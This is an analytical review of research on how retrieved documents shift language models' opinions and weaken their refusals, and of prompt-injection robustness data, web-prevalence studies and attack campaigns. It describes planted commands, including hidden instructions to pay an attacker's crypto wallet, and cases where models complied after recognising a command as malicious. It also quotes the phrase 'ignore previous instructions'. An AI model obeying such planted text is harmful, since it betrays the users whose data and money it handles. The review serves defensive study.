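Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, define a belief shift as a change in the probability of an answer *y* to a question *x* once the model has some text *c* in its context:

p(y | x) → p(y | x, c)

Suppose a model supports stricter gun laws in 80% of runs, but in 60% after it reads a pamphlet against them. The shift is 20 percentage points. A shift in behaviour can be measured the same way, by counting actions instead of answers.

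A shift of this kind shows that the text made a difference but not why. The 20 points could come from a good argument, from the model treating the question as one about the pamphlet, or from the mere presence of more text. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a model's statements may not match its internal representations, and they measure only answers and actions.

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) distinguishes the latent core of values in a model's weights from the values the model expresses, which also depend on its context and reasoning. Retrieved documents don't alter the weights, so on this account they can change only the expressed values. This answers the question by definition, but it doesn't help an operator much. An agent whose decisions are all skewed while a document is in its context is a problem even if its weights haven't changed. It is more useful to ask how far the change spreads,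 for instance to questions the document never mentions or to unrelated tasks.

### Political opinions after reading

Geng and colleagues had six models choose whether to support or oppose 51 policies, such as gun control and a ban on single-use plastics. Each model then read political writings of up to 80,000 words, drawn from 14 topics, half conservative and half progressive, and answered the same questions again. In a separate research condition, an agent searched the web for material about the same works and took notes.

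The researchers also set tasks in which an action implied a stance. In one, the agent staffed a border checkpoint and had to admit or refuse a French business traveller who had no documents. It refused, and a second model counted this as support for stricter immigration controls, although an agent with no view on immigration might do the same. These are the shares of stated positions and actions that changed:

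| Model | Stated, after reading | Behaviour, after reading | Stated, after research | Behaviour, after research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 27.2% | 23.3% | 10.8% | 24.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.4% | 17.8% | 10.6% | 14.9% |
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 10.1% | 1.7% | 9.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0% | 25.6% | 9.5% | 23.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.2% | 9.1% | 10.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7% | 15.6% | 5.3% | 10.8% |

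The same paper reports much larger shifts for GPT-5, of 54.7% after debate and up to 72.7% after persuasion. Those shifts occurred in conversations about moral dilemmas and safety questions in which another model argued against GPT-5's position, so they are weak evidence about the effect of documents.

Stated positions changed less after research than after reading. Geng and colleagues point out that research agents mostly collected short excerpts and summaries, partly because of copyright restrictions. The researchers also varied the length of the reading from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens. Longer reading generally produced larger shifts with two conservative works, but with two progressive works a shift appeared early or not at all. The researchers had picked these four works because they produced visible changes, so the length effect may not hold for others.

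The design they describe has no condition in which a model answers the questions twice without reading anything. This is a serious gap, because a model that picks its favoured option with probability *p* will give two different answers to the same question with probability

2p(1 − p)

If a model chose its favoured option 93% of the time on every question, about 13% of its answers would change on a retest even if it read no documents, which is roughly GPT-5's figure. If it did so 84% of the time, about 27% would change, which is close to Grok 4's 27.2%. We don't know how consistent these models are on these questions, but some of each figure in the table is probably noise.

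Geng and colleagues report that reading consistently moved stated positions towards the politics of the text, so chance can't explain all of the changes. However, the net movement was smaller than the headline figures. Conservative texts raised GPT-5's share of conservative answers by 7.2 percentage points, from 21.6%, and progressive texts lowered it by only 1.4 points.

To find out which parts of the texts mattered, the researchers then blanked out up to 200 of the sentences closest in meaning to each question. This did not consistently reduce the shifts, and they conclude that the broader framing of the text drives the effect more than specific information does. But they also tried giving the models only the closest sentences. With conservative texts, ten such sentences changed 77% of Grok 4's answers, compared with 90% for the full text. Either part of the text produced most of the effect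 by itself, which may mean that recognising the text's politics is enough to shift the model's answers.

The instructions may have encouraged this. They required the model to summarise the passages that "fully capture the spirit of the document", so it had been writing in that spirit just before it answered the questions. A model that kept writing in the same voice would give more conservative answers on plastics and taxes without any change in outlook.

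Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment on models released in 2026. The closest evidence is from Usman, who detected no effect on OpenAI's Codex from a long run of one-sided documents.

### Whose opinion the model gives

Kaur (2025), in *Echoes of Agreement*, ran a shorter version of the test with a better baseline. Four models rated 62 political statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), with ten runs per condition and varied wording. Kaur then added one argument for or against each statement:

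| Model | No argument | Supporting argument | Opposing argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R | −0.38 | 0.39 | −1.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.39 | 0.35 | −0.53 |
| Llama 3.2 | −0.31 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| Mistral | −0.28 | 0.79 | −0.58 |

Most of the averages moved towards the argument, but supporting arguments hardly affected DeepSeek-R1, and Llama 3.2 agreed more with the statements even after opposing arguments. Answers to some statements barely changed, including those to one about the superiority of "our race". Kaur attributes the shifts to sycophancy, models' tendency to agree with whatever the user presents. The prompt asked for the "correct opinion" and supplied a single argument, which could reasonably be interpreted as a request to use that argument.

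Small changes in a request can determine whether a model gives an opinion. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026) reports that asking models to describe the range of existing opinions suppressed their own stance as much as asking what experts agree on. A confident claim from the user drew out a position almost as strongly as a direct invitation to give one, and more strongly in several models. A retrieved document can similarly change the apparent request, making a question about a policy look like a question about what the document says.

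Added text can also make a model's answers less accurate even when it contains no argument. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026), the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on factual questions fell from 79.4% to 22.4% when the context contained a false statement. Accuracy also fell when the context was a true statement, or even the model's own earlier answer.

Other experiments suggest that something in the model limits these shifts. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) found that answers moved towards the user's stance, but only within bounds set by the model's own leaning on the topic. *PoliticsBench* (2026) put eight models through role-play in several stages and scored their politics from −100 to 100. No model's score changed by more than 8.5 points between the first stage and the last. This shows that political leanings can persist through a conversation, but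 not that they would persist after a model read a long one-sided text, which the study didn't test.

### Political framing carried from sources into answers

An answer can take on a political slant even when nobody asks the model for an opinion. In *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave models a question about a news event and three articles on it, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. They called a fact slanted if only one side reported it and including it could sway readers, so a slanted fact can still be true.

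One question was how Dan Bishop's association with Donald Trump helped him win a congressional election in North Carolina. The Fox News article opened with a Trump rally, while the other two articles focused more on the ballot scandal that led to the election. The generated answer credited the rally with energising Republican voters and mentioned the scandal briefly at the end.

Across 1,907 questions, Llama 2 7B reproduced 55% to 60% of the slanted facts from each side. It also reproduced about 48% of the other facts, so it showed no sign of filtering out the slanted ones. The researchers left GPT-4o-mini out of the comparison between sides because it had helped build the benchmark. All the other models tested repeated a slightly larger share of the slanted facts from the right than of those from the centre. The gap was 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points and could be chance for any one model.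 Deciding what counts as slanted is also difficult, and the automatic labels agreed only moderately with those of human annotators.

In this case the model is plainly reporting its sources, but its answer is still slanted. Yang and colleagues, who studied one-sided evidence, note that a model that follows its documents more faithfully is also more likely to pass on the documents' stance. In *How Temperature Shapes Ideological Discourse in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?*, Salari, Amamou and colleagues (2026) varied temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each word is. Answers matched the source's ideological language most closely at moderate temperatures and less closely at low ones. Slanted answers are a problem for a user who wants a balanced account, but a model can give them without having adopted anyone's politics.

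### Fewer refusals after retrieval

Changes in how often models refuse harmful requests are harder to explain as models just reporting what is in the documents. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested five small models on harmful requests with and without access to outside documents. On one set of requests, the models refused 75% to 90% of the time on their own and 57% to 68% with Wikipedia. On another set, designed to elicit bias, Llama 3.2 refused 80% of the time on its own and 50% with Wikipedia. The 50% was lower than the 74% refusal rate of a version of Llama whose refusal mechanism had been deliberately disabled.

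With Llama 3.2, one retrieved document caused most of the loss of safety, and further documents added little. Better retrieval didn't restore the refusals. When the researchers raised the share of relevant documents that the retriever found in a separate test from 17% to 50%, safety improved slightly at best. Safety did not fall on harmless requests.

Yu and colleagues suggest that retrieval shifts the model towards gathering and summarising information and away from assessing whether it should help. But their agents also had instructions to search and answer, which the models without retrieval lacked, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the documents from the effect of being set up as an agent.

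Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, built a framework called AgentREVEAL to do that. They matched 320 harmful requests with 1,405 real web pages, and sorted the pages by whether they opposed or enabled the harmful act. Eight open models had to fetch a given page and then carry out the request. GPT-4o scored each response from 1, a safe refusal, to 5, full compliance:

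| What the model received | Average harmfulness |
|---|---|
| The request alone | 1.80 |
| A relevant page opposing the act | 2.25 |
| A relevant neutral page | 2.71 |
| A relevant page enabling the act | 2.91 |
| An irrelevant page | 1.72 |

Pages that contained warnings or counterarguments made seven of the eight models more harmful on average than they were with no page. As a control, the models received the same instruction to fetch a page and base their response on it, but the page was irrelevant. Harmfulness stayed near the baseline with these pages, so neither the instruction nor the extra text can explain the effect.

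In one case, Qwen2.5-14B refused to write a bomb threat when it had no page to read, but wrote a detailed one after reading a fire warden's page about evacuation and incident reporting, which contained no such threat. Nawal and colleagues found that the harmful details in such responses often came from the model. When they masked the words specific to the subject but left the page's disapproval in place, the model went back to refusing. They suggest that a relevant page activates knowledge the model already has.

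The models appeared to value safety less after reading these warnings. If they had adopted the documents' values, they should have become more cautious. They also weren't repeating their sources, which didn't contain the harmful material. The better explanation is that the page weakened the refusal without replacing it with a new stance.

Timing also contributed. Harmfulness averaged 2.44 when the model fetched the same page in response to a harmless first message and received the harmful request afterwards, compared with 2.66 when it did both at once. The model may have become less likely to stop once it had started on the task.

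The effect was much smaller in some commercial models. Opposing pages raised the score by 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, which refused most of these requests anyway, but by 0.61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

An agent's own notes can have the same effect. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, let agents save lessons from harmless web tasks and retrieve them later. They then measured how often the agents carried out harmful browser tasks. To check whether longer prompts were to blame, they replaced the notes with extra system instructions of the same length:

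| Model | No notes | Retrieved notes | Extra system instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The notes described how to complete tasks and contained no opinions about safety, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that this made the agents more ready to act. Retrieving more notes made the agents less safe. Notes about past refusals reduced the harm but also made the agents refuse harmless requests.

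### Whether a stance affects unrelated work

A real change in outlook should show up in tasks unrelated to the document. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) call this effect persuasion propagation. In their example, an agent accepts a claim about who is responsible for online privacy and then researches treatments for diabetes.

They gave agents an argument against their position on one of five issues, then asked them to agree or disagree, restate the position and name a consideration they would apply in future. A control group had a neutral conversation with the same number of turns. Both groups then did unrelated coding or web research. The main model was the small GPT-4.1-nano, and these are its averages for research:

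| | No earlier conversation | Neutral conversation | Persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 83 seconds | 61 seconds | 96 seconds |
| Searches | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Websites visited | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.4 |

Jeong and colleagues emphasise that agents spent 56% more time on research after persuasion than after a neutral conversation. But in time taken and websites visited, the persuaded agents were closer than the neutral group to agents that had no earlier conversation. The neutral conversation therefore seems to have changed the agents' behaviour more than persuasion did, perhaps by making them hurry.

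The agents' stances don't explain the difference, because agents that the argument had failed to persuade behaved much like those it had persuaded. Agents that more often changed their stance and kept the new one through eight unrelated questions didn't reliably show larger changes in their later work. Stances were also unstable to begin with. Llama 3.1 8B changed its position and kept the change in 87% of runs that used no persuasive tactic, more than under any of the five tactics.

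Another test skipped the persuasion and stated the agent's belief just before the task. Agents made an average of 3.2 searches when told that they believed a claim, compared with 4.4 when told that they disbelieved it and 4.3 in a neutral group. This is better evidence that a stated stance can affect unrelated work, but disbelief is also a stance, and it made almost no difference. The results concern how much research the agents did, so they don't show that the privacy claim slanted what the agents wrote about other subjects.

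### Compared with system prompts and training

System prompts have more authority than retrieved documents, so they might change an agent's apparent values more. Nobody appears to have tested this directly by giving one group of agents a stance in the system prompt and another group the same stance in a retrieved document. The closest test is a control by Zhao and colleagues, which added neutral detail to the system instructions but none of the lessons from the notes. It shows that length didn't cause the notes' effect, but it doesn't compare the authority of the two positions.

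Stances assigned in a prompt can have large effects. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) gave seven open models 200,000 invented personas and found that political answers varied with the persona, and varied more widely in larger models. Such stances can also last. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), at most 1.9% of personas played by GPT-4o drifted from their early value positions over simulated conversations.

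A model playing a persona may hold its stance less deeply than a model trained to hold it. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) compared beliefs trained into models with the same beliefs given as a persona description in the prompt. The researchers controlled for how closely each possible reply resembled the text that had supplied the belief. The trained belief still affected the models' choices, with a coefficient of 0.51, but the persona's coefficient fell from 0.28 to 0.02, so resemblance to the prompt accounted for nearly all of the persona's effect. The experiment didn't include documents, but if they work like personas, reading them would produce a similarly shallow change.

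Documents can also pull an agent away from its assigned goals, more easily in some directions than in others. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) gave coding agents constraints that conflicted with values such as security and privacy, and added comments pressuring the agents to break those constraints. The agents readily dropped constraints that opposed those values but were slower to abandon the values, though enough pressure from comments could still overcome a safety-related value. This suggests that the models have dispositions that make some documents more influential than others.

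### Experiments that would settle the dispute

Researchers could separate the explanations by adding a few controls to the reading experiment:

| Test | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Ask the same questions twice with no reading | How many answers change by chance |
| Replace the document with neutral text of equal length | How much of the shift comes from extra text |
| Set unrelated tasks and score which way they lean | Whether the stance spreads beyond the subject |
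| Delete the document but keep the agent's later writing | Whether the influence outlasts its source |
| Measure activations before and after reading | Whether the model represents the stance as its own |

The first two take little extra computation. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026), which studied how examples in a prompt affect models, used random text of matching length as a control. This control needed only one more pass through the model for each example. Without it, the researchers could not have separated the effect of the examples' content from the effect of a longer prompt.

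The scoring could also separate a model's own position from the position its context favours. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) does this for users' requests. Its researchers ask for opposite stances on the same question and score each response by how far it leans towards the side the model prefers when forced to choose. For the two scores s₁ and s₂, where s₁ comes from the request for the model's preferred side:

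own influence = (s₁ + s₂) ÷ 2

influence of the request = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ 2

The same arithmetic would work for documents. Suppose a model scores 3 after reading documents that support its position and 1 after reading documents that oppose it. The model's own influence is 2 and the documents' influence is 1, so it mostly kept its position. Scores of 3 and −3 would give 0 and 3, meaning the documents entirely determined its position. A large influence from documents would still not show whether the model had been persuaded or was only reporting what it read. To find out, researchers would need to ask the model separately what the documents say and what it would advise.

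Deleting the document is a more informative test if the agent keeps the summaries, plans and replies it wrote after reading it. Clearing the whole context would reveal nothing, because it returns the model to its starting point. If the stance remained after only the document was deleted, it would be coming from the agent's own writing, and an agent that saved that writing to memory could bring the stance into a later session.

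Measuring a model's activations could provide the most direct evidence. *The Impact of Ideological Discourses in RAG* (2026) cites a finding by Kim and colleagues that political perspectives form linear patterns in these activations. A probe trained on those patterns could show whether they change after the model reads a document and whether the change persists during an unrelated task. The probe would have to distinguish a model that takes a conservative position from one that is only describing conservatism, since both might produce the same pattern.

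## Is the problem shrinking as models improve?

There are good reasons to expect better models to be harder to mislead. They may be better at telling a stranger's command from a user's, or at spotting that five reviews came from one person. When Claude Opus 5 came out in July 2026, Anthropic's Boris Cherny called it "our least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

But people also give better models more to read and more to do. Anthropic points out that any web page, advertisement or script could carry a command to a browser agent, which can fill in forms or download files. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), one tester used that model to migrate 680,000 lines of code in less than a day. A job of this size can involve thousands of files, any of which could contain text written by a stranger. A model that uses its context more fully may also be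 influenced more by each document.

Both expectations fit into one formula:

expected successes = hostile documents read × success rate per document

If attacks' success rate falls to a tenth of its earlier level but agents read ten times as many hostile documents, attackers succeed as often as before. Developers' tests measure only the success rate.

### Injection tests in system cards

Many developers release each new model with a system card, which describes how they tested it. In June 2026, VentureBeat compared what developers disclosed about prompt injection in these cards. Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4.8 against prompt injection in tool use, coding, computer use and browsing. OpenAI gave one score for GPT-5.5, based on known attacks through connectors, which link a model to outside services. Google published no injection score for Gemini 3.x. The comparison predates GPT-6.2 Astra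 and Gemini 4.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives results for several models on four tests. One uses 1,130 attacks from a public competition run by the security firm Gray Swan, covering 28 scenarios such as stealing private data. In the coding and computer-use tests, an automated attacker called Shade gets 200 attempts at each scenario. The browser test places attacks by professional testers in 129 simulated environments, with ten attempts at each.

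The table shows attack success rates with extended thinking on and no added safeguards. The competition column gives the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, and the others give the share of single attempts that succeeded:

| Model | Competition attacks, 15 attempts | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
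| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |

Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 in every test, but more capable models were not always more robust. Mythos 5 did almost as badly as Opus 4.8 in the browser, even though it has the same underlying model as Fable 5, which Anthropic considers at least as capable overall as Opus 5. Sonnet 5, from a cheaper line, did best in the browser. This suggests that training specifically against injection matters at least as much as general ability.

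Results for other companies' models were also mixed. Given 15 attempts, the competition attacks succeeded 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol, only slightly below the 20.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. The less capable GPT-5.6 models did worse, at 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. Anthropic ran this comparison itself, but it tested its own models without added safeguards, while the public versions of the other companies' models may have had some.

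The competition's participants attacked earlier models, and Shade's developers also tuned its coding attacks on earlier models. An attacker who tuned these attacks on Opus 5 might do better, as adaptive attackers have against many trained defences. But the tests are harsher than real life in other ways. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually don't know the exact task and risk detection if they keep trying.

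### What a score of zero means

No browser attack succeeded against Opus 5 with auto mode on. Auto mode is Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards, which checks incoming text for commands and blocks dangerous tool calls. The Decoder reported this result under the title *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The result depends on both the model and the safeguards, since 3.7% of attempts succeeded against the model alone.

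A sample of 129 scenarios can also miss a rare weakness. If 2.3% of all such scenarios were vulnerable, the chance of drawing 129 that were all safe would be:

(1 − 0.023)^129 ≈ 0.05

The result is therefore compatible with about one scenario in 43 being vulnerable. That is still a large improvement on the 81 scenarios in which at least one attack on an unprotected Opus 4.8 succeeded.

### Uneven progress

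Newer models are not always more robust. According to a blog post by cozypet, Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 described the model as less robust to prompt injection than Opus 4.7 when tested without safeguards.

Results also differ by setting. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The coding result therefore greatly understates the risk of letting the same model control a desktop.

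Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports similar or better results than Opus 5 on every injection test it includes. It also discloses a regression, which Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) explains. The model is better than before at resisting commands in web pages and tool results, but worse at resisting commands in text that users paste in. A possible cause is that pasted text arrives inside the user's message, so a model that had learned to distrust tool results might still obey it, but neither source establishes this.

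Smaller models can improve too. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes this improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5. In Motwani's tests, an undefended Haiku 5.5 also resisted planted memories far better than the larger Sonnet 5.5.

Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, needs its own figures, because the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 in the browser shows that results for an Opus model can't be assumed to hold for a Fable model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists prompt injection among the subjects of its system card.

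### The missing test of persuasion

Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 defines prompt injection as "a malicious instruction hidden in tool results". The card's injection tests therefore cover commands but not fake reviews or one-sided evidence. The OpenAI score in VentureBeat's comparison also concerned injection attacks.

Independent research suggests that models resist commands much better than persuasion. A single competition attack succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 0.5% of cases and against GPT-5.6 Sol in 3.1%. In Bi and colleagues' experiment, pages promoting fictitious brands fooled the same two models in roughly a third to a half of the runs that encountered them. The tests also differ in the kind of mistake involved, since recommending a bad product is less obviously wrong than leaking private data. Even so, a low injection score does not imply that a model resists persuasion.

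The Opus 5 card contains one hint of the same weakness. Anthropic had Mythos 5 compare a draft of the card's alignment section with internal records. The review noted that Opus 5 could pass on claims from other AI agents to users without verifying them. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and plans to test such settings.

### Planted commands on the open web

Success rates matter less if agents rarely encounter hostile text. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, published in April 2026, gives the best available estimate of how common planted commands are. The researchers searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". They then reviewed the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles that only discussed such commands.

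The researchers confirmed planted commands on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages, or about 8 per million. This rate is a minimum, because the search could miss commands in unusual wording or other languages. The search also could not detect persuasive claims that contained no command. The study's total of 11,722 pages includes pages found through targeted searches of two other databases, so it shouldn't be used to calculate prevalence.

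Most of the commands were not attempts to rob anyone. The researchers sorted all 15,387 by aim, and some had more than one:

| Aim | Commands | Typical request |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | Return random numbers |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | Do not train on this content |
| Expose automated visitors | 3,096 | Include a certain word if you are an AI |
| Unclear | 2,632 | Ignore earlier instructions and do something else |
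| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | Give only a positive review |
| Steal data | 13 | Reveal the system prompt |

In the Common Crawl sample, site operators had placed 81% of the commands, many apparently to deter scrapers. Comments and other user posts accounted for under 2%. The commands also tended to last, as 66% of the pages with archived copies from a year earlier already contained one then.

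The study found that 87% of the commands were invisible to human readers. Some were in places that browsers never display, such as page headers, and many others were hidden by tricks such as matching the text colour to the background.

The researchers gave 13 models 100 of these pages to summarise, each in four formats, and checked all 5,200 responses by hand. The models followed the planted command in 81 responses (1.6%). Small models followed it 4.2% of the time and closed commercial models 0.6%, which supports the view that better models are safer. But large open models, at 1.2%, did no better than medium ones, at 0.6%.

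Models followed 3.9% of commands in plain text but only 1.1% in HTML, the code behind a page, which can reveal that text is hidden. Part of the difference came from models failing to process long pages at all. In six cases, a model identified a command as malicious and still complied.

The task was only to summarise a page, so these rates don't measure how often an agent with access to email or money would cause harm. Exposure may also have grown since the crawl. The study cites Google's finding that malicious injections in Common Crawl rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

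### Campaigns, demonstrations and confirmed harm

Some attackers want money. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found on live websites. In both, the attackers manipulated search rankings so that agents would be more likely to find their pages.

One site posed as the documentation for a Python library. It contained hidden instructions for coding agents to fix an error by buying a $3 licence key, paid for through the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. Zscaler ran its own agent on the site with 26 models, and four made the payment.

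The other site imitated DeBank, a service that tracks cryptocurrency holdings, and told agents to treat it as the authoritative source. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged it legitimate when they had no trusted reference to the real site. No model made that mistake when the real site was available for comparison.

The campaigns were real, but the payments and misjudgements happened in Zscaler's own tests. Mascellino names no outside user whose agent lost money. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing tools to attack agents this way, which is evidence of intent but not of successful theft.

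*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four demonstrations by researchers from July 2026, which belong in a separate category. In one, Manifold Security showed that a browser extension could forge a user's click and make Claude for Chrome read the user's Gmail. That flaw didn't involve the model's judgement of documents, so a better model wouldn't necessarily fix it.

False claims on the BBC's hot-dog page and in fake reviews exposed on Chinese television have already changed what public products told people. Neither case came with a count of people harmed. Few victims have been confirmed, which may mean that attacks rarely succeed, but a person who books a worse hotel because of a planted review would probably never find out.

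### Many pages at a low rate

A low success rate can still produce many successes across a large service. Suppose a company's agents read a billion random web pages a day. If 8 pages per million contained a planted command, the agents would encounter about 8,000 such pages and, at a compliance rate of 1.6%, obey about 125. Most of these would be harmless requests for random numbers. But agents don't read pages at random, and an attacker who manipulates search rankings can reach them far more often.

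For a single user, the more relevant figure is the chance that at least one attack succeeds. If each hostile page succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance over *n* such pages is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of n attacks independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that they all fail is (1 − p)^n. At a 1% success rate, ten hostile pages give a 9.6% chance of at least one success, and 100 give a 63% chance.

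The formula assumes that every attack has the same chance and that one result reveals nothing about the next. Published tests allow a check on this, because they report both the rate per attempt and the result after many attempts. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the rest are from the Opus 5 system card:

| Test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
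|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, competition attacks | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 33% |
| Opus 5, browser without safeguards | 3.70% | 10 | 31% | 9% |

The formula overestimated the risk every time because successful attacks cluster. In the browser test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded at least once in 11 environments and never in the other 118. Within those 11, more than 40% of attempts succeeded on average. If attacks always succeeded on 1% of tasks and never on the rest, repeated attempts would not raise the risk above 1%.

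Clustering is less reassuring for a company with a million users. If many of them run the same model with the same tools, a page that deceives one agent may deceive most of the others that read it. At a rate of 0.2%, 1,000 agents that read hostile pages would have two failures on average. The total would usually be close to two if failures were independent, but if they were clustered, most pages would cause none and an occasional page would affect hundreds of agents at once.

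Attackers can also copy the pages that work and stop using the ones that fail, so one month's success rate may not hold the next month.

### Evidence that would settle the question

Researchers could measure progress in resisting misleading documents by testing each new model on the same set of documents. The set would need genuine warnings and accurate reviews as well as false ones, since a model that ignored everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The researchers would also have to keep some documents private so that developers couldn't train on them.

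A fixed set would still measure only how well models resist old attacks, so the testers would also need attackers who adapt to each new model, with the same time and number of attempts for each. If the testers reported results after one attempt and after many, and the number of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded, readers could tell whether a model had become safer in general or had only a few weak points left. When it published the system card, Anthropic was setting up a bug bounty for Opus 5, in which outsiders attack the model directly.

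Incident counts are the other missing evidence. Developers could publish how many attacks they detected in real use, how many succeeded and what users lost, along with the number of tasks their agents performed. Without the task count, a rise in incidents might only reflect wider use of agents. Persuasion would be harder to count because victims often don't notice it, but developers could check a random sample of recommendations against independent evidence.
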